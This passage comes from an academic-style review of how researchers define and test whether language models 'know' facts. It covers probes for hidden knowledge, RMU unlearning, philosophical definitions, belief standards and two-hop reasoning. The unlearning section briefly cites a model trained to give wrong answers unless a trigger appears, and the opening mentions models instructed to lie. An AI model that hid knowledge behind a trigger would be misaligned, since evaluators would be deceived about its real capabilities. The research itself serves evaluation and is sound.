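
The models gave the right answers whenever they weren't told to lie, so the facts in this test were not hidden in the sense of *Inside-Out*. The test also shows the model all the options, so it measures recognition. It is more useful for distinguishing a model that withholds an answer from one that doesn't have it.

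### What unlearning does to recognition

Developers sometimes train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. After Dingeto applied one such method, RMU, to Gemma-2-9B, recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, about the same as the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer. But recognition stayed at 0.85 in a version trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a trigger.

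When RMU targeted only cybersecurity, recognition fell most in that field, to 0.34, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry.

Dingeto treats the drop as evidence that the knowledge is gone. But RMU works by disrupting the model's internal representations of the unwanted material, and the probe reads those same representations. The drop shows that the facts no longer appear there in their old form, but the parameters may still contain them. Dingeto acknowledges that other researchers have recovered much of the lost ability with a little further training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly argues that even a below-chance result from a truth probe does not by itself show that the information was lost. Dingeto's method also can't distinguish erased facts from facts that the model never learned.

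### Hidden, or waiting for the right prompt?

Calderon and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation of hidden knowledge, which is that the model has stored these facts but can recall them only in the right context. All 1,000 samples in *Inside-Out* came from the same prompt, which asked for only the answer. Repeating a prompt changes the random choices among tokens but not the context. Asking Gemma who makes the Volvo B58 bus might have been enough to get the right answer.

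Sok and colleagues provide some support for this reading. They let Llama-3.1-8B reason before answering and drew 16 samples for each question it had first got wrong. At least one sample was right for 59% of these questions. In the Gemma 3 models, 16 samples with reasoning also produced a right answer far more often than 16 without it. Some of these right answers must be lucky guesses, but changing the context seems to help more than sampling repeatedly from the same one.

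On this reading, the probe may be detecting real stored facts that are hidden only under one prompt. Researchers could test this by taking the 7.2% of questions where the probe ranked the right answer first but the model almost never gave it, and asking them in other wordings, with reasoning, and after a passage that leads up to the fact. For comparison, they would do the same with equally obscure questions where the probe had ranked the right answer low. If right answers appeared much more often in the first group, the probe would have found facts that the model can express. If right answers in the first group never appeared under any prompt, the case for knowledge that only a probe can reach would be much stronger, provided the probe also passed the controls for wording and likelihood.

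## What would it take to say that a model knows a fact?

Suppose a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". Petroni and colleagues would say the model knows the fact, because they required only that it predict the missing word. Calderon and colleagues required right answers to four questions, and Gekhman and colleagues required every right answer to rank above every wrong one. The same model could meet the first standard and fail the other two.

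Saynova and colleagues pointed out that the answer could come from a stored fact or just from a Swedish-sounding name. We will call a model the name guesser if it has only the name to go on.

| Requirement | Test | Would the name guesser pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | Check it in a reference work | Yes |
| The answer is not luck | Ask about invented people with Swedish names | No, it would say "Sweden" for them too |
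| The answer is stable | Reword the question | Probably |
| Related answers fit | Ask for her nationality and native language | Yes |
| The model can use the fact | Ask for the capital of the country where she was born | Yes, if it has stored the capital of Sweden |

A model that only guesses from Lindgren's name meets the requirements of stability, coherence and use as well as truth, because her name suggests every answer. These requirements help only when the further answers can't be guessed from the same clue. Lindgren was born near the small town of Vimmerby, which nobody could work out from her name. A model that names Vimmerby has almost certainly stored something about her birth, though a model that can't name it may still have stored the country. Testing a model on invented people doesn't settle whether it knows the fact either, since a model can guess from names and still have stored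 Lindgren's birthplace.

It is also debatable whether the name guesser is merely lucky. A person who sees Lindgren's name on a book and concludes that she was Swedish has a fairly good reason. But the guess does not depend on where she was born. If she had been born in Detroit, like the aviator Charles Lindbergh, the name guesser would still have said "Sweden".

### Five definitions from philosophy

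In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five philosophical definitions of knowledge and worked out what each would require of a language model.

| Definition | Philosopher cited | Requirement for a model |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Crispin Sartwell | It is confident of the true statement and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it |
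| Justified true belief | Robert Nozick | It is confident of the true statement, and people can at least partly inspect the reason |
| Knowledge as a basic concept | Timothy Williamson | The statement is in its "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue | Linda Zagzebski | It is confident of the true statement only because it aims at the truth |
| Belief that supports good predictions | J. L. Austin | It is probably right about the statement and about relevant things that follow from it |

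Being confident here means giving "Sweden" more weight than rivals such as "Norway", whatever its raw probability.

The first definition is very strict, because infinitely many things follow from any statement. Fierro and colleagues tried a small version of the test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Taken literally, the last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by the first definition the model didn't know that they are. By Austin's definition it did, since it is right about mammals most of the time. But the contradiction may come from reading a loose generalisation as a strict rule. People usually take "Do mammals lay eggs?" as a question about typical mammals, and a zoologist might also say no.

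Plato discussed a version of the second definition long before Nozick. Nozick's theory is better known for requiring that a person would not have believed the statement if it had been false. The name guesser fails that condition. A model that learned Lindgren's birthplace from biographies would probably meet it, because the biographies would have been different if she had been born elsewhere.

To check for justification, Fierro and colleagues suggest finding a training text that states the fact, or asking the model to explain its answer step by step and checking the steps. Neither method shows what produced the answer. A model could have guessed "Sweden" from the name and then written a correct explanation that mentions Vimmerby.

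Zagzebski's definition deals with a problem that Edmund Gettier raised in 1963, that a belief can be true and held for a reason but right only by luck. For example, someone sees a dog in a field, takes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and there happens to be one hidden from view. The virtue definition does not count such beliefs as knowledge, but it is hard to say what aiming at the truth would mean for a model. Fierro and colleagues suggest checking whether the model recalled or guessed the answer, which is roughly what PrISM is designed to do.

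They also surveyed 105 people, about 53 of them philosophers and 38 computer scientists.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the justification definition | 47% | 57% |
| Agree with the virtue definition | 62% | 57% |
| Say that language models know things now | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Say that they could in theory | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

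Fierro and colleagues think philosophers and computer scientists disagree about models partly because they define knowledge slightly differently. The groups differed over defining it as true belief, which 52% of the computer scientists accepted and 49% of the philosophers rejected. But both groups favoured the definitions based on justification and virtue, so definitions probably don't explain the whole disagreement. A large majority of the philosophers also rejected the "knowledge bank" definition, which was based on Williamson's theory. Williamson claims that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts such as belief and justification. That doesn't imply that a mind stores knowledge separately, so the philosophers may have been rejecting the paper's version of his theory more than the theory itself.

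### Standards for belief

Most of these definitions require the model to believe the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out criteria for saying that it does. They look for an internal representation of truth, a pattern in the model's hidden states that marks a statement as true or false and helps determine the output.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation. Economists and philosophers often infer people's beliefs from their choices, for example by offering bets. But a model can't collect winnings and may not care about money, while researchers can read and alter its internal states far more precisely than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards that an internal representation can meet to varying degrees.

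- **Accuracy:** it should mark statements correctly in areas where we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** if it marks "Lindgren was born in Sweden" as true, it should mark "Lindgren was not born in Sweden" as false, and rewording should make no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same pattern should work across subjects, such as birthplaces and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it, so that changing the mark changes the output in a fitting way.

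Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because many other properties coincide with truth in a test set. A probe might instead detect whether a statement is both true and easy to verify online, or whether most Westerners believe it. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Researchers can test coherence without an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't believe both that it is and that it isn't. Uniformity is doubtful for the models studied so far. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

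Some critics argue that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things in the process. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. This reply shows that a model can have beliefs, but the four standards are still needed to establish whether a particular model does.

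These standards concern a general marker for truth, so they don't directly test whether a model has stored a particular fact. A model could store Lindgren's birthplace and answer questions about it correctly without marking any statement as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single belief-like representation.

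### The case for judging by behaviour

People attribute knowledge to one another without looking inside anyone's head. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that researchers can study models similarly, by varying prompts and testing predictions about the outputs. They defend a method, not a definition of knowledge, and regard work on model internals as complementary. But their arguments support the view that well-tested behaviour is a proper basis for saying that a model knows something.

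Behavioural tests can reveal shallow abilities as well as impressive ones. Holtzman and Tan describe a study of shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The model did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others. Prompts alone showed that it hadn't learned the general rule. Researchers can test what a model knows about Lindgren in the same way, by asking about Vimmerby and about invented people. This approach also works on models whose internals outside researchers can't inspect.

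Small changes to a prompt can change the answer. This is a common objection, but Holtzman and Tan reply that the sensitivity is useful to a scientist because it shows which features of the text affect the model. They also argue that a model gives answers only together with a prompt and a method for choosing words from its probabilities. They count better results from a better prompt as a capability of the whole system.

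The behavioural view is reasonable for someone who wants to use the system, but it can mislead someone studying what the model has stored. Zhong and colleagues' random network held no facts, yet it answered some of the LAMA benchmark correctly when given prompts found by search. A defender of the behavioural view could fairly answer that this control was itself a behavioural test.

### The case for finding the cause

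Two models can give the same answers to a set of behavioural tests for different reasons. The best argument for looking inside them is that those reasons may predict what the models will do in cases nobody has tested. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed internal features that represent Texas and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Its answer therefore depended on an intermediate representation of the state, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside it.

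Researchers could run the same test on the capital of Lindgren's country of birth, replacing "Sweden" with "Norway" inside the model and checking whether "Stockholm" becomes "Oslo". But the name guesser would probably pass this test too, since it also represents Sweden internally. To show that the model had recalled a stored fact, researchers would also have to find out what activated "Sweden". Methods for this are still limited. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

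### Using a fact in a second step

A two-hop question requires a model to find one fact and use it to look up another. It is a good test of use only if the model can't reach the answer through a shortcut, as it might with Lindgren and Stockholm, where she lived for most of her life. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, avoided this by linking unrelated facts, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Each type of question had so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

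The models had to answer two-hop questions immediately, without writing out any steps. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% right. With the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question to allow more computation, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini got 46% without the added numbers. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimated that there was a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the score.

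Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, yet it correctly answered 99.7% of the single-step questions, and 96.8% of the multi-step questions when it could reason in writing. So its ability to use these facts depends heavily on whether it can write down the steps. That seems a poor reason to deny that it knows them, since people also need paper for some problems.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) used newly trained facts to rule out shortcuts. For example, one can train a model to say that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, then ask it for the head of state of the country she is a citizen of. The original training text can't have linked her to the answer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could state the new facts 97–100% of the time and had already stored 86–91% of the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. If they could combine the two freely,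 they should have answered at least 83% of the questions that required both, but after ordinary training they answered about 30%. They answered 51–54% of the same kind of question when it used their original facts.

To find the cause, Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the person's country with the model's state when it reads the country's name. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on sentence-completion versions of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement came from inserting the right content and not just from disturbing the model. Shi concludes that the models can reason with the new fact, but that training stores it in a form suited to saying the country's name and not to looking up facts about the country. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* proposed a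 similar explanation in 2024. The result may not apply to a fact like Lindgren's birthplace, which models learn from many different sentences in their original training.

Other work also suggests that stating a fact and using it depend on partly different processes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can use flexibly. Once "France" is active among them, the model can recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked these representations, Claude could still recall simple facts but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The method for finding these representations is approximate, and its basic form finds only concepts that fit in a single token.

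### Disputes about words and disputes about evidence

*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) calls a model's failure to use newly trained facts the "Knowing-Using Gap". The name implies that a model knows a fact once it can state it. Someone who thinks that knowing a fact includes being able to use it would say that the model doesn't know it yet. People on both sides could accept all of the paper's experimental results, because they disagree only about what "know" means. Which definition is sensible depends on the purpose. Stating facts is enough for a quiz, but planning a journey also requires combining them.

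Whether the name guesser is lucky or has a weak justification is also mostly a question about words, but we need experiments to find out whether a given model is a name guesser.

The behavioural and representational views disagree partly about what counts as knowledge and partly about how models will perform. Suppose a model passed every possible behavioural test, but researchers established that it had no shared representation of Lindgren's birthplace, only a separate mechanism for each question. The model would know the fact on the behavioural view but not on the representational view, and no further result would settle the disagreement. In practice, though, nobody can run every test, and the two views lead to different predictions about untested questions. If shared representations matter, models that have them should do better on new combinations of facts than models that lack them but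 did equally well on earlier tests. If they did no better, there would be much less reason to make an internal representation a condition of knowledge.
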